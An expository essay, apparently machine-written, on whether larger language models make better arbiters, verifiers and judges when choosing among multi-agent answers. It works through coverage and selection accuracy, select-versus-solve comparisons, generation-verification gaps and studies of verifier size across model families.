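# Does a larger language model make a better arbiter of group decisions?

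## What does an AI arbiter do for a group?

An AI arbiter is a language model whose choice among a group's answers or positions becomes the group's decision. The group usually consists of AI agents, which are language models given a task and some freedom in how to do it. Developers run several agents at once because one attempt often fails where another by the same model succeeds. They then need a way to settle on one answer. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three common ways: the agents vote, they discuss until they all agree, or another model decides. Tillmann notes that handing the decision to one model gives a clear stopping point but also concentrates power, so any bias in that model can directly affect the result.

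The usual instinct is to choose the strongest available model as the arbiter. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that developers currently check answers with strong, mostly closed models, assuming that a model that is better at solving problems is also better at checking solutions. Researchers can test that assumption by keeping the task and answers fixed and changing only the model that decides.

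### One question, five agents

Suppose someone gives five agents a passenger list and asks for the mean age of the people who travelled second class. Some ages are missing. Three agents write code that counts a missing age as zero and report 28.1. The other two leave out the missing ages and report 29.9, which is right. Each agent is a solver, a model that produces an answer from scratch. Their answers, along with any reasoning or code attached, form the candidate pool.

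The agents may confer before the group's answer is final. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had a committee of five agents do this on 2,450 medical reasoning questions. Each agent answered alone, read the others' answers, confidence scores and evidence, and could then revise its own answer. A final model received the output of both rounds, without labels showing which round each text came from, and gave the committee's answer. In the passenger list example, the two might persuade the three or give in to them.

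Papers use the terms verifier, judge and arbiter loosely for the next step, so this section defines them. A verifier marks a single answer correct or incorrect without seeing the answer key. Zhou and colleagues write this as a function V(x, r), which equals 1 if the verifier accepts response r to problem x and 0 if it rejects it. A good verifier gives 0 to the code that returns 28.1 and 1 to the code that returns 29.9. A judge compares two or more responses and names the best one, even if all of them are poor. A verdict from a verifier or a judge is not binding. A model becomes an arbiter when the system adopts its choice, and it may well verify each candidate or compare them in pairs to make that choice.

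An arbiter's instructions can be very short. One prompt in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) instructs a "representative agent" to "gather and integrate the perspectives of all agents to form one final conclusion". Designers differ a good deal in what else they give the arbiter. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026), agents operate websites, and at each step the arbiter gets the current page, the distinct actions proposed, and the number of votes for each. The system in *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2026), which predicts how a compound acts from profiles of treated cells, restricts its arbiter much more. The arbiter cannot look anything up and may choose only candidates with a recorded history of evidence, and fixed checks then filter its choice.

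A governor is an arbiter with standing authority to accept a group's decision, overrule it or reopen it. A model's authority is separate from the quality of its judgment, and *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) isolates the effect of authority by applying two rules to the same review. One model proposes a decision and a second model reviews it. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always takes effect. Under the narrow rule, it takes effect only if the review correctly documents that the proposal breaks a fixed requirement and that the replacement meets it. On a set of policy-choice tasks, the broad rule replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones, and it did so with both reviewers, one of 8 billion parameters and one of 24 billion. The narrow rule left all 96 unchanged, but Ali acknowledges that it does so by construction, so the main finding is the amount of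 damage under the broad rule.

Part of that damage came from the form the reviewer had to fill in, which always required a recommendation. In a follow-up test, Ali added an explicit option to keep the proposal, and the 8-billion-parameter model kept all 48 correct proposals while the 24-billion-parameter model replaced them all. The two models come from different developers, so this is poor evidence about the effect of size, but it shows that a larger reviewer can do more damage than a smaller one.

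A language model can also help a group of people as a facilitator instead of an arbiter, leaving the decision to them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tests a facilitator on groups in which each member has part of the information needed to make the right choice. The model has no access to the facts about the options and intervenes only in how the discussion runs.

### Why size might help, and why it might not

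A larger model has usually learned more facts and conventions in training, so it is more likely to treat a missing age as missing. It also tends to handle long arguments better, which matters because arbiters have a lot to read. Tillmann cites a derivation that when every agent reads every other agent and one judge receives the entire history at the end, the judge's reading load grows with the square of the number of agents.

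However, choosing may need less ability than solving. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factorisation, where it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but trivial to check a proposed pair. If choosing from a pool of answers is similar, a small arbiter could do nearly as well as a large one. Researchers test this by comparing how well a model selects answers with how well it solves the same problems alone.

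An arbiter that can only pick from the group's answers is also limited by what those answers are. If all five agents count the blanks as zero, its only option is 28.1. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families answered questions directly. When all four agreed, they were right 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of college-level questions. On the remaining unanimous questions, an arbiter of any size would also have been wrong if it could only pick from the panel's answers.

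The arbiter may also make the group's mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same answer. A larger model makes fewer errors overall, which should help, but its remaining errors may be ones that others make too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports such a pattern on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. The leading commercial models were more accurate than open ones, but they shared more of their remaining errors with each other.

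### Coverage times selection

Two quantities capture most of what an arbiter can do for a group. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use coverage for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. They raised it from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250 attempts by a single model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. Software comes with tests that can pick out the attempt that works. Where there are no tests, a model has to find it, and selection accuracy is the share of pools containing a correct answer from which it picks a correct one. For an arbiter that can only pick,

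group accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy.

If a group answers 100 questions and the pool of candidate answers includes a correct one for 80 of them, coverage is 80%. Suppose a majority vote, the usual baseline because it needs no further model, gets 64 right. Its selection accuracy is then 64 out of 80, or 80%, and an arbiter with a lower selection accuracy would do worse than the vote. An arbiter with 85% selection accuracy gets 0.85 × 80 = 68 right, one with 90% gets 72, and a perfect one gets 80. Of the 36 questions the vote gets wrong, an arbiter can correct at most 16, because the other 20 have no correct candidate in the pool.

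These numbers are close to real ones. In *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), four agents wrote code to answer questions about data tables, and the same model then chose among the results. Over 263 such choices, at least one result was right in 77.6% of cases (the coverage), and the model chose a right one in 86.3% of those, so the system was right 66.9% of the time. A majority vote on the same pools got 63.1%. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three models each answered 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and coverage was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was present in only 43% of cases.

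| | Coverage | Majority vote | Vote as a share of coverage | Most a perfect arbiter could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 64% | 80% | 16 points |
| Picariello and colleagues | 77.6% | 63.1% | 81% | 14.5 points |
| Ma and Zhang | 87.7% | 78.4% | 89% | 9.3 points |

Selection accuracy can overstate how much an arbiter contributes. The pools in Picariello and colleagues' system held 3.66 usable candidates on average, of which 2.32 were correct, so a random pick was right 62.9% of the time. That corresponds to a selection accuracy of about 81%, which makes the arbiter's 86.3% a modest gain. Voting did no better than a random pick because no two candidates matched in 63.9% of decisions.

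The multiplication also fails when the arbiter can do more than pick a candidate. In *Debate, Not Voting* (2026), the arbiter rules on three programs that read chemical structures from images, and it can give an answer that none of them gave. With Claude Opus 4.8 as arbiter, the system got 76 molecules right that all three programs had missed, and missed 65 that at least one program had right. These gains and losses roughly cancelled, so the system matched the ceiling for selection within the margin of error. Picariello and colleagues let their selector reject the whole pool and send the agents back to work. This could in principle raise coverage, but the selector rejected only 6 of the 59 pools that had no correct candidate.

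More varied solvers improve coverage, because at least one is more likely to produce a right answer, but they make selection harder, because the arbiter has more wrong answers to sort through. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which variety hurts the group when the selector's quality is below a threshold and helps when it is above. If that is right, a better arbiter helps a varied group more than a uniform one.

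### What counts as a larger model

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and developers usually quote it in billions. A size ladder is a series of increasingly large models, called rungs, that all do the same task and ideally come from one family. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, and their set shows that rungs seldom differ only in size. Google's Gemma 2 models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion, come close. The three Llama models come from different releases (3.2 at 3 billion, 3.1 at 8 billion and 3.3 at 70 billion), so each step up changes the release as well as the size. The set also includes a 7-billion model from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen and an 8-billion model from the next, which gives some idea of the effect of a new generation at nearly the same size.

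Parameter count can be a misleading measure of a model's size, because some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they process. Picariello and colleagues' main model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time. They compare it with Qwen3.5-9B, which has fewer parameters in total but uses all 9 billion. The two models also come from different generations. On a single attempt, the 35-billion model scored 39.0% and the 9-billion model scored 37.8%. With extra agents and retries, their best results were 70.7% and 63.4%, respectively. Each model filled every role in its own run, writing the code as well as judging it, so it isn't possible to tell how much of that gap is due to the arbiter.

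Capability is what a model can do on some measured task, and it's often what people mean by "bigger". Ma and Zhang call one model stronger than another when its own majority vote is more accurate, and they state that they do not mean parameter count alone. There is little alternative to comparing closed models by capability. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two arbiters in *Debate, Not Voting*, so that paper compares two product tiers, again from different releases.

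Thinking time, the amount of reasoning a model writes out before it answers, can also affect accuracy. Ji and colleagues ran one model, Mimo v2.5, on the same 11,241 questions with its optional reasoning off and again with it at a medium setting. With the same parameters, a majority vote over 16 answers got 20.3% right with reasoning off and 61.8% with it on. Those results are for solvers, but many arbiters also have optional reasoning, so comparing a large reasoning model with a small non-reasoning one can't separate the effect of size from the effect of reasoning.

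### Decisions without an answer key

The passenger list has a correct mean age, and anyone can check an arbiter's choice against it. Suppose instead that the five agents speak for five departments that must divide a budget. They may agree on every fact and still want different things. There is then no correct answer to check against, so "better" needs another standard. One could ask whether the division is fair by a stated rule, whether the departments accept it, or whether the arbiter rules the same way when the departments swap names or speak in a different order. These standards can conflict, since a division that every department accepts may still be unfair to one that bargains badly.

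Tillmann infers from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem that no optimal decision procedure exists for groups of models. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once, including that no single member dictates the outcome. Tillmann's conclusion seems too strong for questions of fact, because the agents' answers are then evidence about something outside the group, and a benchmark can show which procedure finds the right answer most often. The theorem does apply to the budget, and appointing an arbiter avoids it only by giving up one of the conditions.

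Ali's policy tasks sit between the two kinds. Seven invented parties each want a different policy, so their interests conflict, but Ali also fixes the standard for the best policy in advance. One party has a guaranteed minimum, and the best policy is the one that respects it with the smallest total loss across all seven. This standard gives each task a right answer that a program can score. Another standard, such as sparing the worst-off party, could make a different policy correct. When asked to propose a policy itself, the 24-billion-parameter model gave the six unprotected parties too little weight. In 88 of 96 tasks, it wrongly chose the policy that best suited the protected party.

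Most studies that compare models across a range of sizes test factual decisions, largely because an answer key makes thousands of choices easy to score. Zhou and colleagues use only mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems with objective answers, and they expect their results to apply wherever people can reliably define and check correctness. The budget decision for the five departments is not such a case.

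## Can a model select an answer it could not find?

An arbiter can reach the right answer by comparing the candidates and checking their reasoning for errors. It can also ignore their reasoning, solve the problem again and pick whichever candidate matches its own result. On the passenger list, an arbiter that compares would read the candidates' code and notice that one version counts missing ages as zero, while an arbiter that re-solves would write its own code, get 29.9 and pick the candidate with that answer.

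Larger models usually solve more problems, so a larger arbiter that selects only by solving the problem itself will also select better. But such an arbiter isn't much use to a group, because a developer could ask it for the answer directly and drop the other agents. An arbiter is useful to a group if it can recognize right answers that it would have missed alone. This section is about whether models can do that, and whether larger ones do it better.

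### The same model with and without candidates

In the select-versus-solve comparison, a researcher runs one model twice on the same problems. In the solving run, the model sees only the problem and gives its own answer. In the selecting run, it also sees a pool of candidate answers that includes a right answer, and it picks from the pool. The researcher then sorts each problem into one of four categories, by whether the model solved it and whether it picked a right answer.

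Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* on 1,080 tasks, many of them group decisions under a stated rule. In one, four residents rank four apartments, but one resident has not said whether she prefers apartment 1 or apartment 3. The rule is to choose the apartment whose unhappiest resident is least unhappy. Whichever she prefers, apartment 1 is nobody's last choice and each of the other three is somebody's last choice, so the model should choose apartment 1 without asking her. In other tasks, the model must ask about a missing preference because it affects the choice, or propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements because no option meets them.

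In the solving run, the model wrote its own response. In the selecting run, it chose from four complete responses, exactly one of them correct. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced these results:

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Selected rightly | Selected wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 1,020 | 12 | 1,032 |
| Unsolved alone | 25 | 23 | 48 |
| Total | 1,045 | 35 | 1,080 |

The most informative cell holds the 25 tasks that Gemini got wrong alone but right with candidates. These are 52% of the tasks it could not solve alone, compared with the 25% expected from a random pick. The 1,020 tasks in the largest cell are much less informative, because an arbiter would get them right whether it compared the candidates or solved the tasks again. Those tasks dominate the overall solve rate of 95.6% and selection accuracy of 96.8%, which almost completely obscure the result on unsolved tasks.

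### What an arbiter that only re-solves would score

Before crediting a model with judgment, one needs to know how well it would select with none. Suppose the pool has k candidates and exactly one is correct. The arbiter ignores their reasoning and solves the problem itself, with solve rate s. If its answer is right, it finds the match and picks it. If its answer is wrong, there is some chance m that the same wrong answer is among the candidates, and it then picks that one. Otherwise nothing matches, and it guesses, with a 1/k chance of being right. Adding up the ways to succeed gives

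selection accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/k.

With four candidates and m = 0.5, an arbiter that solves 0.4 of the problems selects correctly with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5/4 = 0.475. A larger model that solves 0.7 of the problems selects correctly with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5/4, or about 0.74. A study that reported only those two figures would seem to show that the larger model is a much better judge, even though neither model judges the candidates and both guess at random when they cannot solve the problem.

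On unsolved problems alone, the formula gives (1 − m)/k, which is 12.5% in this example. This is worse than a random pick because half the time the arbiter's own wrong answer is in the pool and the arbiter chooses it. So the bar for the unsolved cell is at most 1/k, and it is lower whenever the arbiter and the solvers make the same mistakes.

Re-solving can make the group worse than the arbiter alone. Suppose coverage is 80% and the arbiter solves 70% of the problems whether or not the pool contains a right answer. The group then gets 0.8 × 0.74, or 59%, while the arbiter alone would get 70%. The group loses the problems that the arbiter solves but for which no candidate answer is right.

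The formula assumes that seeing the candidates doesn't affect how well the arbiter solves the problem, that its guesses are evenly spread, and that it doesn't prefer text resembling its own. It also treats m as a constant, although m probably depends on how similar the arbiter is to the solvers. If a model scores above the line, seeing the candidates helped it, but it may have either compared them carefully or relied on a superficial clue. If it scores below the line, the candidates misled it.

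Models often give different answers on different attempts, so a model may be able to solve a problem it missed the first time. If it has an even chance of solving each of a set of problems on any attempt, a second run will solve about half of the ones it missed, without the model seeing any candidate answers. A study with only one solving run will count some of these problems as unsolved but selected, and mistake them for evidence of judgment. The remedy is to run the solving condition again and count how many misses the model recovers.

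Some evidence suggests that model judges rely on solving the question themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 1,200 model responses, including responses to a new set of finance questions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of that paper, reports that judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, and that a human-written reference answer greatly improved their agreement with people. A judge that solves the question again to check a response would behave this way, because the reference gives it the answer it failed to find. The finding doesn't prove that judges work this way, though, because questions a judge can't answer also tend to be harder, and wrong answers to hard questions may be harder to spot by any method.

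### Three recent models on the same tasks

In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave each model the same 1,080 tasks twice without candidates, once with neutral wording and once with a sentence reminding it that it could ask questions or relax constraints. Because the wording differed, this isn't an exact repeat, but the number of tasks missed in one run and solved in the other gives a rough idea of how much a fresh attempt recovers.

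| | Solved alone | Selected rightly | Re-solving line (m = 0) | Missed tasks recovered by selecting | Missed tasks recovered by another attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 97.6% | 96.0% | at least 33 of 58 | 18 of 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 25 of 48 | 18 of 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5% | 83.1% | 90.6% | 57 of 135 | 63 of 142 |

The re-solving line here uses m = 0, the most generous setting for an arbiter that doesn't judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is above it, and all of its net gain comes from the tasks about constraints. Alone, it solved 327 of those 360 tasks. Given candidates, it solved all 360, including the 33 it had missed. Its score barely moved on the other two kinds of task. The constraint tasks require finding an arrangement that meets every requirement, or else the cheapest change that makes one possible. That takes a search, whereas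 a model can check a proposed arrangement one requirement at a time.

Gemini's total is almost exactly on the line. It recovered 52% of missed tasks by selecting and 35% by trying again, but with about 50 tasks in each group, the difference could easily be noise. When selecting, it got all ten of its missed constraint tasks right but only 15 of the other 38.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did worse when it chose from a menu containing the right answer than when it wrote its own. It solved 57 tasks that it had missed, about the share that another attempt recovers, but failed 104 that it had solved. Most of the decline came from tasks where acting was right but the model chose to ask or to change something. It did this on 174 of 540 such tasks, up from 89 when it wrote its own answers. Every menu included two options of this kind, and the model may be more likely to pick a plausible question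 from a list than to come up with one itself.

These three models aren't a series of increasing size, but the table shows that models that solve problems well can differ in whether seeing candidate answers helps them at all.

### Is multiple choice just easier?

One objection to all such comparisons is that multiple choice is an easier test. A model can guess, and it can rule options out without knowing which remaining one is right. The wrong options may also be too easy to reject. In the apartment task, one wrong option was to ask the resident to compare apartments 1 and 2, which her ranking already settled. A model could discard that option without working out the decision.

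Guessing is the easiest of these to correct for. If a model selects correctly with probability a, its chance-corrected score is

(a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k),

which is 0 for random picking and 1 for perfect selection. This correction has a convenient link to the re-solving formula. When m = 0, the corrected score of an arbiter that only re-solves is exactly its solve rate, and when m is above 0 it is lower. A corrected score above the solve rate therefore can't come from re-solving and guessing alone, at least under the assumptions above.

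By that test, models can be much better at selecting an answer than at producing one. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) asked 18 open models to name the mythological figures who fill 27 roles, such as supreme sky god, in ten cultures. The models produced the right name 26% of the time on average, but they selected it 67% of the time, or 63% after the correction for chance, when given the ten figures who fill the same role in the ten cultures.

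This study also includes several size ladders. It doesn't report the four cells, but its averages set a floor for the important one. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, produced 26% of the names and selected 83%. Even if it selected every name it could produce, the other 57 points must come from the 74% it couldn't, so it selected at least 77% of those correctly. The same arithmetic for three families gives:

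| Model | Parameters | Produced the name | Selected the name | Selected among names it could not produce, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 9% | 20% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 18% | 60% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 25% | 74% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 billion | 27% | 41% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion | 33% | 73% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 43% | 95% | 91% |
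| Yi 1.5 | 6 billion | 13% | 42% | 33% |
| Yi 1.5 | 9 billion | 18% | 70% | 63% |
| Yi 1.5 | 34 billion | 26% | 83% | 77% |

In each family, the larger models are better at selecting names they fail to produce, so their advantage is not only that they solve more of the questions. The smallest Llama's score is unreliable because it seldom answered with a letter, but the pattern holds without it. This is fairly strong evidence that size improves selection itself when the task is recalling facts.

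How much of this would carry over to an arbiter is less clear, because elimination works unusually well here. All ten options fill the same role, so a model can't simply pick the only sky god on the list. But a model that can match the other nine gods to their cultures could identify the Finnish one without knowing any Finnish mythology. A group of agents would rarely produce a list that allows this. When the models in this study failed to produce the right name, they tended to refuse, hedge or name another figure from the correct culture. A pool built from those errors would contain several Finnish names, and knowing other cultures' gods would not help a model choose among them.

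Wrong options that are close to the right one cause more errors. On questions about Roman figures, 49% of the wrong selections were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% if they had been spread evenly over the nine wrong options. Averages over easy and hard options can therefore hide errors on the comparisons an arbiter most needs to get right.

An unfairly hard solving run can also inflate the gap by lowering the solving score. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested words for family members in Hindi, Tamil and Korean, which may have several terms for one English word such as "uncle". GPT-OSS-120B selected the right term from four options 90.7% of the time but used it in only 36.0% of the messages it wrote. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 77.9% and 24.2%. Correcting for chance lowers the selection scores to about 88% and 71%, so guessing explains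 little of the gap.

Llama's failure to write in the right script explains much of its gap. None of its 162 Korean messages contained Korean script, so the scoring program marked them all wrong, and the gap in Korean was 100 points, compared with 37 in Hindi and 21 in Tamil. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that the wrong options were not especially close to the right ones, and they call their result a gap between test formats rather than proof that the models know the terms, which seems right. A solving run should ask for an answer in a form the model can produce, or problems it could solve will end up in the "unsolved" row.

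Selecting an answer isn't always easier than writing one. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in open and multiple-choice form, with several rounds to revise their answers. The models did better with options on questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They did better without options on TinyTruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that tend to provoke common misconceptions. A list that includes a popular myth suggests the mistake to a model that might not otherwise have made it. The models also often revised wrong answers they had written themselves, but rarely abandoned a wrong option they had chosen.

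The best wrong options for judging arbiters are answers that solvers actually gave. They are plausible in the way real mistakes are, and they make m an observed quantity. Moving the correct answer around the list also helps, as Li and colleagues did by putting it in each of the four positions 270 times. Finally, a researcher can show the model the options without the question. If it still selects well, the options alone reveal the answer.

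### Choosing among a model's own answers

Many groups of agents are copies of one model, and the arbiter is often another copy. The candidate answers are then like those the arbiter would give itself, so to choose well it must be able to tell its own good answers from its bad ones.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained each of five models to write summaries, say whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. Because each model was trained on every task, the summariser and the critic had the same knowledge. The generator-discriminator gap is the difference between how well a model tells good answers from bad and how well it writes good ones. Saunders and colleagues added critique as a third ability to compare.

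Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that scale improved critiques more than summaries. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' ability to describe flaws catching up with their ability to detect them. Even their larger models could apparently detect flaws they failed to describe. If that also holds for arbiters, an arbiter's written reasons may be a poor guide to how good its choice is.

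Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a measurement that they could apply to many models. They have a model f answer a question many times and a verifier g score each answer. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers after filtering or reweighting by those scores, minus the accuracy before:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

J is average accuracy, û_g is the verifier's score for an answer, and w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". In the paper's example, a model answers an arithmetic question five times and gets three right, for an accuracy of 60%. The verifier keeps three answers, two of them right, so accuracy among the kept answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points.

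A model that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point, however well it verifies. The relative gap adjusts for this by dividing the gain on each question by the room for improvement, then averaging over questions. In the example, the room for improvement is 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%.

Song and colleagues measured both gaps on two sets of mathematics problems, drawing 128 answers per question from models in several families. The results depended heavily on how the verifier gave its score:

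- When the model reasoned in writing and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. It seemed to grow in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend.
- When the score was the probability the model put on the word "Correct", results were erratic. Some mid-sized models, including Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 at 14 and 32 billion, had no gap or a negative one.
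- The smallest models had no positive gap under almost any method, even though they solved a fair number of the problems.

Pretraining computation depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so this trend isn't purely an effect of size. A positive gap also doesn't prove that a model is exercising judgment. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, $10, 60% of the time, and the wrong answers $6 and $8 20% of the time each. A verifier that solves the question again for each answer, and keeps only the answers that match its own, will keep 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the kept answers rises to 82%, a gap of 22 points, even though the verifier never looks at the reasoning behind them. Majority voting works for the same reason, because right answers tend to match each other more often than wrong ones do.

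Song and colleagues also held the answers fixed and changed only the verifier, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for Qwen2 models on grade-school mathematics, using written reasoning and a score:

| Answers from | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
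| Qwen2 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger verifiers did better in every row, and the smallest one made the answers of the two larger models worse. The gains shrink as the solver improves, partly because there are fewer mistakes to fix and partly because, as Song and colleagues suggest, a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. These results support using the larger verifier if a developer can afford it, but they don't show why it is better. The 72-billion model can solve many problems that the 0.5-billion model can't, so much of its 21.6-point gain could have come from solving the problems itself.

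Anyone can check a filled sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, but a language model may need to be large to do it. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2 models on 4-by-4 puzzles and found that filtering answers did not meaningfully improve accuracy for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The 72-billion model was right only 8.8% of the time, but filtering its answers raised accuracy to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data includes many worked checks of mathematics but very few of sudoku, so small models would have to reason out how to check a grid.

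On Natural Questions, a set of factual trivia questions, filtering added less than one percentage point of accuracy at every model size, though accuracy itself rose from 6.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to 41.5% for the 72-billion one. Song and colleagues argue that a model has either learned such a fact or it hasn't, so checking its answer gives it no new information.

That seems to conflict with the mythology results, where models selected many names that they couldn't produce. The tests differ in several ways, including how the models gave their verdicts, but the source of the right answer most likely explains the conflict. In the trivia test, a model sorted answers it produced itself. In the mythology test, the researchers supplied the right name and nine others that were easy to rule out. An arbiter choosing among answers from copies of itself is closer to the trivia test,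 and on factual questions it may add very little at any size. If the solvers are different models, one of them can supply a name that the arbiter would recognise but not recall, and a larger arbiter then has more chance to help.

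## Do larger models verify answers more reliably?

An arbiter can work as a verifier, checking each candidate answer separately and choosing from those it accepts. How much a larger model helps then depends on which of a smaller model's mistakes it avoids.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Judging a verifier takes both rates, because one that accepts every answer has a perfect TPR and one that rejects every answer has a perfect TNR.

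Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, hides this problem when most answers are right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. A verifier that accepts all 100 is 90% accurate but useless, because it rejects none of the wrong ones. Another verifier accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones. It is only 80% accurate, but 97% of the answers it accepts (72 of 74) are right. Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, ranks the second verifier higher, at 80% versus 50% for the first.

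Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, although these errors seldom do an arbiter equal harm. Rejecting one right answer does no harm when four of five candidates are right, but when only one is right, rejecting it means the arbiter gets the question wrong.

### Fifteen models checking one another

In an early study of verifier size, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A solver wrote 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem, and a verifier trained on labelled solutions scored them and picked the highest-scoring one. The 6-billion-parameter solver with a verifier slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter solver without one. When the researchers varied the two sizes separately, a large solver with a small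 verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. They suspected that their verifiers relied on fairly coarse clues, which would explain why a small one worked well enough.

Those verifiers were specialists, whereas most arbiters today are general models following a written instruction. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 such models, 14 open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o, as both solvers and verifiers. They used 12 benchmarks, which supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge and 901 problems of reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every problem 64 times, which gave its solve rate. Each verifier then marked eight answers per problem from every solver, four right and four wrong where the solver had produced enough of both. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the share of all 15 models' attempts that got it right.

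Averaged over all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solve rate. But a larger model doesn't always have a higher solve rate. Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% of hard mathematics problems, while Qwen3-32B, a next-generation model with less than half as many parameters, solved about 60%.

The straight line also breaks up when one separates the problems by difficulty:

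- On medium problems, which 40% to 50% of attempts got right, the relationship stayed nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems (10% to 30%), balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 0.65 after some early gains. In the other two subjects it hardly rose at all.
- On easy problems (80% to 90%), it rose steadily until the verifier could solve about 90% of them. Beyond that threshold, small improvements in solving came with large improvements in verification.

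Zhou and colleagues illustrate these patterns with a few pairs of models on mathematics, each including Qwen3-32B. All the figures are approximate.

| Share of all attempts that were right | Other model in the pair | Gap in solve rate | Gap in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.2 | 0 |
| 40–50% | A model that solves half of these problems | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 90–100% | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.1 |

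A high correlation can make the effect sound bigger than it is. The correlation is highest on medium problems, yet models that solved 30 percentage points more of them had balanced accuracy only 5 points higher.

The easiest problems are the most interesting for an arbiter. Both models in that pair solve nearly all of them, so each could check answers almost perfectly by solving the problem again and comparing. A gap of 0.1 means at least one of them, presumably the 7-billion-parameter model, fell well short of that. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a problem and still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution. If so, the larger model's solve rate doesn't reflect its advantage in checking answers.

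The plateau on hard problems shows that replacing a model that mostly fails with one that fails somewhat less often does little for verification. "Hard" here means hard for these 15 models, and even the best of them solved at most about 60% of the problems in the 20–30% band. The plateau may not hold for a newer model that finds the same problems easy.

### Rejecting right answers to hard problems

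Problem difficulty mainly affected the true positive rate, the share of right answers that a verifier accepts. This rate fell as problems became harder, whatever the verifier's family or size, while the ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the instructions and when they repeated the mathematics tests with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B.

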